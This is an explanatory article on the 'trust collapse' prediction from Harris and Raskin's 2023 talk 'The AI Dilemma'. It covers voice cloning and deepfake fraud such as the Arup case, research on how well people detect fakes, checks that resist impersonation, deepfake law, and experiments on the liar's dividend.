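# "Trust collapse" in The AI Dilemma: synthetic media, impersonation and the liar's dividend

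## What the talk claimed and what "trust collapse" means

"Trust collapse" is a predicted harm of artificial intelligence, in which synthetic media and impersonation destroy people's trust in communications, institutions and evidence. Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, including deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a version of the prediction in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave in San Francisco on March 9, 2023. Harris, a technology ethicist, and Raskin, an interface designer, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for more ethical consumer technology. Both were known for the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a critique of social media.

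### The talk and its argument

Harris told the podcast host Nate Hagens that he traces the talk to January 2023, when people inside the AI laboratories called him and Raskin (The Great Simplification, *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*, 2026). In a later conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the two then interviewed about 100 people in the field and turned what they heard into a slide presentation. They took it to New York, Washington and San Francisco.

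The San Francisco session was a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers, held five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4. The Center for Humane Technology released a podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), on March 24 and put the video online as *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) on April 5. The center's *Press & Media* page lists later versions, including one for the event organizer Summit, dated June 15, and the Aspen Ideas Festival's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), dated June 28. Harris was still comparing AI with social media at the TED conference in April 2025, in *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*. The center's retrospective page, also called *The AI Dilemma*, puts the video's views at 3.6 million. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* accused the speakers of sensationalism, as did other critics.

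The argument starts with social media, which Harris called humanity's "first contact" with AI. The system behind a feed predicts what will keep each user scrolling. Its engineers wanted only to maximize engagement, he said, and the results included addiction, polarization, fake news and a breakdown of democracy. The "second contact" is with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound. Raskin called the two "curation AI" and "creation AI". He said creation AI was improving on every front at once because, since 2017, researchers had been able to treat images, sound and even DNA as forms of language, so an advance in one area carried over to the others.

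Harris and Raskin attributed the harm to competition. They argued that a technology that confers power starts a race, which "will end in tragedy" if the participants don't coordinate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook, and they thought companies under such pressure would release models before anyone knew what the models could do. They proposed slowing public deployment while research continued, and making developers show that a system is safe.

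Harris read out a list of harms to expect: automated exploitation of code, cyberweapons, "exponential" blackmail and revenge porn, automated fake religions, "exponential scams" and "reality collapse". He did not say "trust collapse" or define "reality collapse", which usually means that people lose a shared sense of what is real. The list is the same in both published transcripts of Harris and Raskin's *The AI Dilemma*, one that names the speakers and one that is edited. The phrase "trust collapse" may have been on the accompanying slide, but neither transcript gives the slide's wording, so its use in the talk is unconfirmed. The talk does cover the idea, mostly in a passage about fake voices and faces some fifteen minutes before the list.

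### Voices, locks and filters

Raskin opened that passage with voice cloning, which generates new speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. He said a technique from the previous three months needed only three seconds of audio. He played a clip in which a real speaker begins a sentence and the computer finishes it, and told the audience they could not hear the difference.

He then described how a criminal might use the technique. The caller phones a child, records a little speech, apologizes for dialing a wrong number and hangs up. The caller then phones the parents in the child's voice, mentions a job application and asks for the child's social security number. According to Raskin, within a week of the speakers thinking up this example, real scammers turned out to be doing much the same. The Center for Humane Technology cites a *Washington Post* report of March 5 in its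 notes to the video. The report is good evidence that such fraud had begun, but it doesn't show how common it was.

Harris extended the example to institutions. He said that a bank that lets customers identify themselves over the phone relies on a kind of lock, and that AI had just opened "all these locks that are locking all the doors in our society". Raskin added that they had tried generating state identity cards. He also showed a TikTok filter that gave a woman fuller lips so convincingly that she could hardly believe it was a filter. He concluded that people would no longer know whom they were talking to by audio or video.

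In the last example in the passage, Harris said that if the Chinese Communist Party wanted to harm the United States, it could ship every American a filter that produces a Biden or a Trump voice. He described the damage as a "cacophony" that would break society "into incoherence", which could happen without anyone mistaking a neighbor for the president. The filters would make a whole channel too noisy to be worth listening to, whereas a cloned child's voice deceives one parent about one call. Harris and Raskin moved from deception to noise as if they were the same problem, which is one reason "trust collapse" needs a tighter definition than they gave it.

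### Four claims that evidence can test

Four statements in and just after this passage are definite enough to check.

Raskin made the boldest claim, that 2023 "is the year that all content-based verification breaks". Content-based verification means judging who someone is, or whether a record is genuine, from how it looks or sounds. Because he said "all", and said that such verification "just does not work", checks by eye and ear would have to fail so often within the year that relying on them became pointless. A single successful fraud would prove him right only if he meant that fakes good enough to pass such a check now existed.

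Raskin also said that none of "our institutions" could stand up to the problem or had even thought about it. A single bank with a plan would disprove this as worded. A fairer version is that in March 2023, most institutions relying on voices, faces or scanned documents had no working alternative. Later preparation would not disprove that version, because it only covers that time.

Raskin said that "none of that would be illegal", and Harris agreed that "we don't have laws against those things". They were talking about the Biden and Trump filters and, more loosely, about deepfakes in general. Someone who uses a cloned voice to trick a parent out of money still commits fraud, so their claim is most plausible for fakes that don't cheat a particular person.

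Raskin predicted that "2024 will be the last human election". He expected people to keep standing for office as figureheads, but "whoever has the greater compute power" to win. Campaigns had been testing rival messages on voters since about 2012. He expected AI to write the messages, make synthetic media to carry them, test them across the whole population and run bots that befriend voters over six years to persuade them. Taken literally, his prediction means that the 2024 election would still be human and the change would come in later elections. Friendships that began in 2023 would not reach six years until 2029. Two months later, Harris brought the date forward. Talking to the editor Sara Frueh (2023), in *The Complexity of Technology’s Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*, he asked whether the 2024 campaign would itself be human, or "information bots flooding the zone". The 2024 campaign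 is therefore a test of Harris's worry, but only an early indication of whether Raskin's prediction is right.

The talk's subject was the race among a handful of companies, and none of these claims was its thesis. Just before reading his list of harms, Harris told the audience that he and Raskin had not been talking about chatbots, bias, deepfakes or lost jobs. Raskin had earlier compared treating the harms of social media one at a time to playing whack-a-mole, and by the same reasoning a better deepfake detector would not remove the cause of the problem. This may explain why the talk's case on trust is so weak. Its voice clip, identity cards, beauty filter and newspaper report show what a forger could do in early 2023, but not that anyone had come to trust anything less.

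### Trust in what, and lost how

Trust in communications is the belief that a call, message or video comes from the person it seems to come from. Trust in institutions is the expectation that a bank, court, newspaper or government will do its job. Trust in evidence is the willingness to accept that a recording or document shows what happened. One kind of trust can fall while another stays the same. A customer may refuse every call that appears to come from her bank because she trusts the bank, which told her to ring the number on her card instead. A juror may doubt a video but still have full confidence in the court examining it.

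People can also respond to fakes in quite different ways, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Trust in | Believing a fake | Rejecting something true | Withdrawing trust altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | A father sends money to a cloned voice | A father hangs up on a daughter who really is in trouble | A family stops acting on any phone call |
| Institutions | A resident pays a fine to a fake tax office | A resident ignores a genuine evacuation order | A resident disregards all official notices |
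| Evidence | A voter believes a fabricated confession | A voter accepts a politician's false claim that a real recording is fake | A voter gives no weight to recordings of any kind |

Believing a fake is a case of too much trust. A father who sends money to a voice scammer believed the call, so a count of voice scams is not by itself evidence that trust has collapsed. If anything, it is evidence that the victims still trusted what they heard. Scams are relevant to the prediction only if victims, and people who hear about them, start to doubt genuine calls. If people reject things that are true, liars can benefit from fakes being common, because they can dismiss true evidence as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. The word "collapse" fits only general withdrawal, in which people no longer try to tell the genuine from the fake.

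Some withdrawal is sensible. Suppose that acting on a fake call does a person ten times as much harm as acting on a genuine one does her good. If one call in ten is fake, she does better to ignore them all. Her distrust is then accurate, because calls have become less reliable, and the harm is that she misses the nine in ten that are genuine. Lower trust in a survey could therefore mean either that respondents have become cynical or that they have become well informed.

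In *AI and Trust*, a talk published in December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a different distinction, between interpersonal and social trust. Interpersonal trust is confidence in a particular person's intentions, and it rests on morals and reputation. Social trust is the ability to rely on strangers and organizations because they behave predictably, and it rests on laws and security technologies. Asking a friend to carry a package across town takes interpersonal trust, and handing it to the post office takes social trust. Schneier says social trust scales. For example, a borrower once needed to know a banker personally, but now an algorithm decides on the loan.

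Schneier was worried about a different danger than Harris and Raskin were. He feared that people would mistake an AI service for a friend and that the company behind it would exploit them, which is again a problem of too much trust. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Generative Identity Initiative* (2025) likewise lists confusion between interpersonal and social trust among the ways generative AI may affect social cohesion. The distinction between these two kinds of trust is also useful for the talk's examples. A mother fooled by a clone of her son's voice does not think worse of him, but she has lost a way of recognizing him. The family can compensate privately by agreeing on a question that only he could answer. A bank's voice check is one of the security technologies that support social trust. Customers cannot fix it themselves and have to rely on the bank to replace it with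 something better.

### When a decline would be a collapse

"Trust collapse" implies a large loss of trust that causes further loss and is not repaired when new checks replace the old ones. Trust can decline for years without collapsing in this sense.

Calls from unknown numbers are a simple model of how a loss of trust can reinforce itself. Scams lead some people to stop answering. Schools and clinics cannot get through, so they switch to other ways of reaching people. Scams then make up a larger share of the remaining calls, which gives more people a reason not to pick up. The process need not continue until nobody answers, since scammers also give up on lines that go unanswered.

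Harris described a similar loop for institutions in his interview with Frueh. He argued that technology breaks shared reality, and that a public without a shared reality will not accept what institutions do about it as legitimate. The technology then goes unregulated and does more damage. His example was the Biden administration's Disinformation Governance Board. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", the phrase went viral, and the board was gone soon afterward. The episode fits the loop, but social media outrage drove it and his account did not mention synthetic media, so it only weakly supports the idea that fakes would have the same effect.

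*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a related scenario in which persuasive AI systems make it impossible for people to know whom to trust. People retreat into ideological enclaves, afraid that anything from outside may be a sophisticated lie, and "consensus reality" erodes. This is closer to reality collapse than to trust collapse, since trust may be very high inside an enclave. Conversely, a society could agree that a phone call is no evidence of who is calling and still keep its shared sense of what is real.

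The hardest condition to judge in advance is whether substitutes can repair the loss. Schneier gives Uber as an encouraging precedent. Driving a taxi used to be one of the most dangerous jobs in the United States, he says, and Uber changed that with constant surveillance and star ratings, which let two strangers share a car with some confidence. For synthetic media, Harris himself suggested one candidate to Frueh, an identity system that verifies that each account belongs to a unique human being. His suggestion limits the claim about society's locks, because it assumes that checks that don't depend on looks or sound can still work. Another candidate is provenance, a verifiable record of a piece of media's origin and edits.

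Tech Policy Press's *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* is about a weakness of provenance, which is that a certificate of authenticity proves nothing to people who distrust the certifier. Trust in calls and recordings can therefore be repaired while people still trust institutions. It collapses fully only if distrust spreads from the fakes to the institutions that could vouch for what is genuine. For example, a bank that gives up voice recognition can send a code to the customer's phone instead, but in a full collapse the customer would not believe the code either.

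## How voice and video impersonation defeats identity checks

Two months before the talk, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could read text aloud in the voice of a person who was not in its training data (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*). It fits Raskin's account of a technique that needs only three seconds of audio.

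### From a three-second sample to a live conversation

VALL-E continues speech much as a chatbot's language model continues text. A program called a codec first cuts each second of the voice sample into 75 slices and gives each slice eight numerical codes, each from a list of 1,024, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes. The model uses these codes and the text to be spoken to predict which codes are likely to come next. One part of the model produces the first code for every slice in order, and another part fills in the other seven, which hold finer detail. The codec then converts the new codes back into sound. A likely continuation of a person's speech is more speech in the same voice, so the model needs no extra training on the new speaker. It can also keep the speaker's mood and the echo of the room.

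Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of speech from about 7,000 people, while earlier systems learned from at most 600 hours. In one test, listeners rated the clones' resemblance to the real speaker at 4.38 out of 5, against 4.5 for genuine recordings. On a set of voices with more varied accents, the clones scored 3.81 and the genuine recordings 4.29. VALL-E also slurred, dropped or repeated some words. Raskin's audience could easily have missed the difference in one well-chosen clip, but the system did not yet work equally well for everyone. Before his talk, the researchers had already warned in print that it might fool voice identification, which is a risk for telephone banking.

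Three seconds of speech is still a common requirement for cloning a voice, but the technology has become better, faster and much easier to get. Microsoft did not release VALL-E. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that its successor matched human recordings on standard tests. By 2026, companies were giving comparable models away. The French company Mistral published one that covers nine languages. Native speakers preferred its clones to a commercial rival's in 68.4% of blind comparisons, according to *Voxtral TTS* (2026). *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports tests in 16 languages of a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

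A voice system that is too slow for conversation can only play prepared messages. Alibaba's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) reports a delay of 97 milliseconds between receiving text and producing the first sound. A person or another program still has to listen and compose a reply, which takes longer, but generating the voice no longer holds up the conversation. Alibaba released the model under a license that lets anyone use and modify it, so the company cannot recall it if people misuse it.

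### From the sample to the payment

A voice used to work as identification because it was difficult to copy. An impersonator now starts by finding a recording of the person's voice, and no check prevents this. A voicemail greeting or a conference video may be enough, and the speaker can't know who copied it.

A person who answers a phone call can identify the caller by the number on the screen and the sound of the voice. A scammer can falsify the number and clone the voice. The scammer then makes an urgent request, often with a reason to keep it secret, so that the victim does not consult anyone. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, cite earlier research in which people went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion.

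The bank's own checks come last, and they usually verify only that the customer is making the payment, not whether she has been deceived. She passes them because she is making the payment herself, with her own password and phone. If the caller wants information instead of money, there may be no check at all, and a social security number obtained this way can help the caller impersonate the victim elsewhere.

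The best-known case went through all these stages. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. It mentioned a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. But the employee then joined a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues, and stopped doubting. Over the following days the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

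Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. According to the police, everyone else on the call was fake. The criminals had made the footage beforehand from publicly available video and added synthetic voices. The figures on the screen hardly interacted with the employee, except to ask for a self-introduction and give orders before ending the meeting.

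The Arup employee was right to be suspicious, and a few years earlier a video meeting with several known colleagues would have been a reasonable way to check. But the criminals were behind both the original message and the meeting. Bank impostors use a simpler version of the same method. PaymentsJournal describes criminals who pass a worried customer to a second impostor, who poses as a government official or FBI agent and confirms the story. If the Arup employee had phoned the financial officer on a number from the company directory, the quality of the video would not have mattered.

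### How well people detect fakes

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes the experiment that most closely resembles a call from a relative. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 people with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using two short recordings of each person. Without mentioning AI, they then asked 304 listeners to judge whether pairs of clips with different words were spoken by the same person. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener always answered "same". When one was a clone, the median listener still answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so the listeners were not just answering "same" to everything.

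Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These listeners were concentrating on the voice, unlike people on an ordinary call, but they did not know the speakers. A father's familiarity with his daughter's voice may help him notice a mistake in a clone, but fear may keep him from listening for one.

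*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024), pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy at telling deepfakes from real media was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 55.5% overall, and the margin of error for the overall figure includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.1% accuracy for still images of faces across 36 studies. Results vary a good deal with the material. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people classified 76% of videos correctly. They did worse on deepfakes than on real videos but were equally confident about both.

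The largest study of fake speech suggests that people have become more likely to mistake real speech for fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged whether clips were real or fake. About half were real recordings, and the rest came from 138 speech systems. Compared with a similar game from 2021, accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on fakes held steady partly because the game included older types of system. Players caught 74.9% of the fakes from those systems, but only 65.4% of those from commercial services and the most common type of open model, which scammers would probably use.

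The fall in accuracy on real speech is worrying, but it doesn't show that people reject real calls from relatives more often than they did in 2021. The players volunteered for a game about spotting fakes, which attracts people who expect to hear them. Some of the real clips also came from collections newer than the first study.

Bhatti and colleagues made their test more realistic by using scripts for bank, tax and prize scams. Participants correctly identified voices as AI or human only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. However, the study had only 22 participants, two human speakers and two AI voices, and the AI voices were generic rather than cloned. It shows that a person reading a scam script can sound artificial, but 37.5% is not a dependable estimate of how people do on scam calls.

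Training offers modest help at best. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, though better players may have been more likely to keep playing. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, because their listeners did better with longer and unscripted speech.

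Raskin's claim that "all content-based verification" would break in 2023 was too strong, because people still do somewhat better than chance in most of these studies. But even at their best, listeners accept about four clones in ten, which is too many to protect a bank account. Harris's narrower point about telephone banking already had support before the talk. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account by playing a synthetic copy of his voice to the bank's voice recognition system.

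### Automated detection and the rarity of fraud

Software detects fake speech better than people do. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, but about 84% of the time on the type of model now most common among open systems. They caution that detectors often fail on systems absent from their training data. But on video, people outperformed the algorithms in both *Is this real?* and *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026). Barrington and colleagues say that most detectors examine a recording afterwards, and that monitoring live calls would raise privacy problems.

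When cloned voices are rare, even a very good detector can flag far more genuine calls than cloned ones. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Out of a million calls, 100 are cloned and 999,900 are genuine. The detector flags 95 of the cloned calls and 9,999 of the genuine ones, so only about 0.9% of flagged calls are cloned.

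A bank that blocked every flagged call would turn away a hundred honest customers for each criminal it stopped. Staff who investigated every flagged call would soon expect each alarm to be false. Improving the detector to catch every cloned voice would hardly help, because it would catch only five more frauds than the 95 it already catches. For half the flagged calls to be fraudulent, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,500.

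The same detector is much more useful where fraud is common. If a bank ran it only on calls asking for a large transfer to a new account, and one in ten of those was a clone, a thousand calls would include 100 clones and 900 genuine requests. The detector would catch 95 clones and wrongly flag nine customers, so about 91% of its alarms would be right. A bank can therefore use a detector to help decide which requests need another check, but can't rely on it to verify every call.

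### What the loss figures include

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all complaints. It is the first edition to include such a count, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

The figure covers complaints of any type that the FBI labels "AI related", including those involving fake profiles and documents as well as cloned voices and deepfake video. Investment scams made up $632 million of it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Scams that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million, according to PPC Land. The label also depends on complainants mentioning AI. Victims who never realize that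 a voice was synthetic don't mention it, and the FBI says the total may be too low. Some others may mention AI only because a bogus investment scheme advertised it.

Losses from all kinds of impersonation are far larger. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, and $798 million from people posing as government officials. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with or without AI, and the losses totaled $3.5 billion. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which need no cloned voice. AARP, an organization for older Americans, points out that the two agencies' data overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice.

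These numbers fit the conclusions of about fifty experts who met in July 2025, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They thought criminals had adopted AI only gradually because older methods still paid well, but they expected impersonation to grow. Cheap cloning has not replaced ordinary deception, at least in reported fraud.

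### Checks that do not depend on a voice or face

The simplest replacement is to hang up and call back. The FTC advises people who receive a demand for unpaid tolls to contact the toll agency through a number or website they know is real, and the same advice works for a call that appears to come from a boss or a son. An impostor normally can't control who answers the genuine number. Criminals can get around this by SIM swapping, which means persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to their own device. The FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, so calling back is still a strong check.

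A shared secret, such as a family password, also works no matter how good the clone is. It fails if someone reveals it, or if a frightened parent forgets to ask for it. One-time codes from a bank have a similar weakness, because a customer can read them out to an impostor claiming to be from the bank's fraud department. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover by people posing as financial institutions' support staff, with losses of $359.7 million.

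With cryptographic keys, the customer has no secret to give away. The customer's phone holds a private key that never leaves it, and the bank holds a matching public key. When the customer logs in, the bank sends a random number, the phone signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. A recording of an old login is useless because the number is different every time. With passkeys, a common version of this method, the phone signs only for the genuine website, so a fake site gets nothing it can use.

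A key would not have prevented the Arup fraud, because the employee who made the transfers was authorized to log in. That kind of fraud calls for a check on the instruction itself, such as requiring a second employee to confirm any large payment to a new account by calling a known number. Keys also don't solve the problem of customers who lose their phones. If a bank restores access after a video call and a look at an identity card, an impostor can bypass the key by claiming to have lost the phone.

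Banks have changed their checks unevenly. In July 2024 Singapore's major retail banks announced that they would phase out one-time passwords at login for customers with a digital token on their phones. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse, up to £85,000, most victims tricked into making domestic transfers. This rule gives banks a reason to question a payment even when they are sure who the customer is. Yet in July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorize moving large sums.

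### Whether any law applies

When Raskin said that "none of that would be illegal", some states already had laws on fakes, in addition to ordinary fraud law. In 2019, Virginia extended its law on nonconsensual sexual images to cover fakes, and Texas banned some deceptive election videos.

A 1991 US law restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so such calls generally need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling came weeks after thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that faked President Biden's voice. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the audio for $150. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, received a $6 million fine for falsifying the caller's number, and the company that transmitted the call received a $1 million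 fine. Kramer also faced two dozen criminal charges for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025.

Lawmakers and regulators have since added rules for particular harms. An FTC rule in force since April 2024 bans impersonating businesses and government agencies and makes it easier for the commission to recover victims' money. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. By 2026, 45 states had addressed sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Harris in the Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*.

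Most of these rules punish what someone does with a fake but don't restrict the tool that made it, so Harris and Raskin were closer to right about the Biden and Trump filters. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is an exception because it also applies to software whose main purpose is to reproduce a particular person's voice without permission. The Act protects a person's voice as well as name and likeness, but it has exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and satire, so it would not stop every impersonation of a president.

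Enforcement also depends on finding the impersonator. Kramer was a consultant in American politics. By contrast, the FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia.

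## How the existence of fakes makes real evidence deniable

Fakes help liars as well as impersonators. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019), an early survey of the harms of deepfakes and possible remedies.

An accused person can dismiss a genuine recording by calling it a deepfake. This is safer than producing a fake that contradicts the accusation, such as a video that places him elsewhere, because he is in worse trouble if someone exposes the fake. For the denial to work, listeners only need to know that someone could have faked the recording. The faked Biden call in New Hampshire, for example, makes it easier for any politician to disown a real phone call. Chesney and Citron pointed out that educating the public about deepfakes also makes false denials more believable.

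A denial can create doubt about what is true, or it can rally supporters against an alleged smear. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, call these strategies "informational uncertainty" and "oppositional rallying". Their examples predate good deepfakes. After police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and urged patience. Anyone who took his advice would suspend judgment, although he had not shown that any particular photo was false. The American mayor Jim Fouts used the second strategy when he called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony" and said his enemies had released them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

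Loyal supporters may not examine a recording at all. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzes comments on a fake recording of the Sudanese general Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Most commenters distrusted it, mainly because it clashed with their politics, and only 10.3% of comments mentioned the use of AI.

### When doubt is reasonable

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how fakes can weaken a genuine recording. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a politician made a damaging remark. If he made it, a genuine recording surfaces with probability 0.2. If he didn't, a fake surfaces with probability *f*. Once a recording has surfaced, the probability that he made the remark is

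(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × *f*)

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such rumors, 500 are true and produce 100 genuine recordings. The 500 false ones produce a number of fakes that depends on *f*.

| Probability of a fake (*f*) | Genuine recordings | Fakes | Belief that he said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the last row, a recording is as likely to surface about an innocent politician as about a guilty one, so listeners are right to stay at 50%. The harm is that the 100 genuine recordings, which all still exist, no longer help anyone tell who is guilty. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) fears that societies may come to discount digital evidence altogether for this reason, and that doing so would be rational.

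When fakes are common, a guilty politician benefits even if he says nothing. His denial adds no information if an innocent politician would also have denied it, but it can change what listeners believe about *f*. If fakes are rare and he convinces listeners that they are common, their belief in the recording falls from 99% to 50%, and in this case their doubt is mistaken. The relevant rate is how often someone forges this kind of recording of this kind of person, not the share of online video that is fake, and voters have little means of knowing that rate.

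### Experiments on false denials

Schiff and colleagues ran the main test of whether false denials help politicians, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they conducted five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw a rebuttal, written by the researchers, that either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

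Two of these experiments presented the scandal to some participants as text and to others as video. The table shows how much each rebuttal raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' answers varied).

| Rebuttal | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating doubt | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
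| Rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Across all four experiments, the average effect for text was 0.17 for messages meant to create doubt and 0.21 for messages meant to rally supporters. Political psychologists conventionally consider 0.2 a medium effect. The rallying message was strongest among members of the politician's own party, with an effect of 0.28, but it also had an effect of 0.17 among members of the other party.

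Video was much harder to deny. Participants may have trusted what they saw, but the wording of the denials may also have mattered. The politician only had to say that a text story was false, but to deny a video he had to say that someone had made a deepfake. The one successful denial of video came in the second experiment, and its cause is unclear. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the second, so the excuse may have become more believable. But the second experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was probably stronger, and recruited people through a different survey company.

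Worry about fakes may not be the main reason the denials worked. In the remaining experiment, which used only text, a denial that raised the problem of misinformation increased support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. Its lead over a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to issue, was 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. Support also rose without a consistent fall in belief in the scandal. Belief didn't change significantly in three experiments. In a fourth, where participants were asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, it fell from 44% to about 36%. Some participants may have liked a politician who fought back.

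Schiff and colleagues also tested a fact-check that rejected the false denial. The fact-check eliminated the gain in support, though the gain in that experiment had been only 0.08.

Their data end in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how people treat video now. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer test from early 2024. Its 182 participants, recruited through German-language social media and a survey site, each saw a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. The two legislators scored 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability among participants who read the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the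 apology.

The gap is large, but an apology for being drunk at work is easy to outperform. Every participant saw a response, so the experiment can't show whether lying works better than silence. The false claim did make participants more inclined to think the clip was manipulated, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings. Most participants were students, and none could vote for the legislators. There is some evidence, then, that falsely denying a video works better than confessing, but whether it now works better than silence is still an open question.

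### Real recordings called fake

In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at a rally in Detroit. *Deepest Fakes* (2026) cites his claim as a case in which deepfakes were in the news even though nobody had created one. The claim was easy to disprove because many people had photographed and filmed the crowd.

People can dismiss real footage as AI-generated with little thought. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. The White House told reporters that the person was a contractor doing maintenance, but when a reporter later asked Trump about the video, he said it was probably AI-generated. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

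People also reject genuine footage without any politician telling them to. AI-generated videos were so common during the 2026 Iran war that people took a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake, according to the *Liar's dividend* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which cites *The New York Times*. Such mistakes can be dangerous. In Gabon, a video showed the president in good health, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues.

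### Courts and the rules of evidence

A genuine recording should be harder to deny in court, which can question witnesses under oath, examine the original device and hear experts, but lawyers have still tried. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers suggested that a recording of Elon Musk might be a deepfake, in a lawsuit brought by the family of a man who died in a Tesla that was using its self-driving feature. CU Boulder (2025) reports that the attempt failed. The judge objected that the argument would let any famous person escape responsibility for recorded statements.

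In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court also accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, according to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026). The council's guidance advises judges to decide such claims on the basis of the other evidence in the case, rather than accept them just because the technology exists or dismiss them without consideration.

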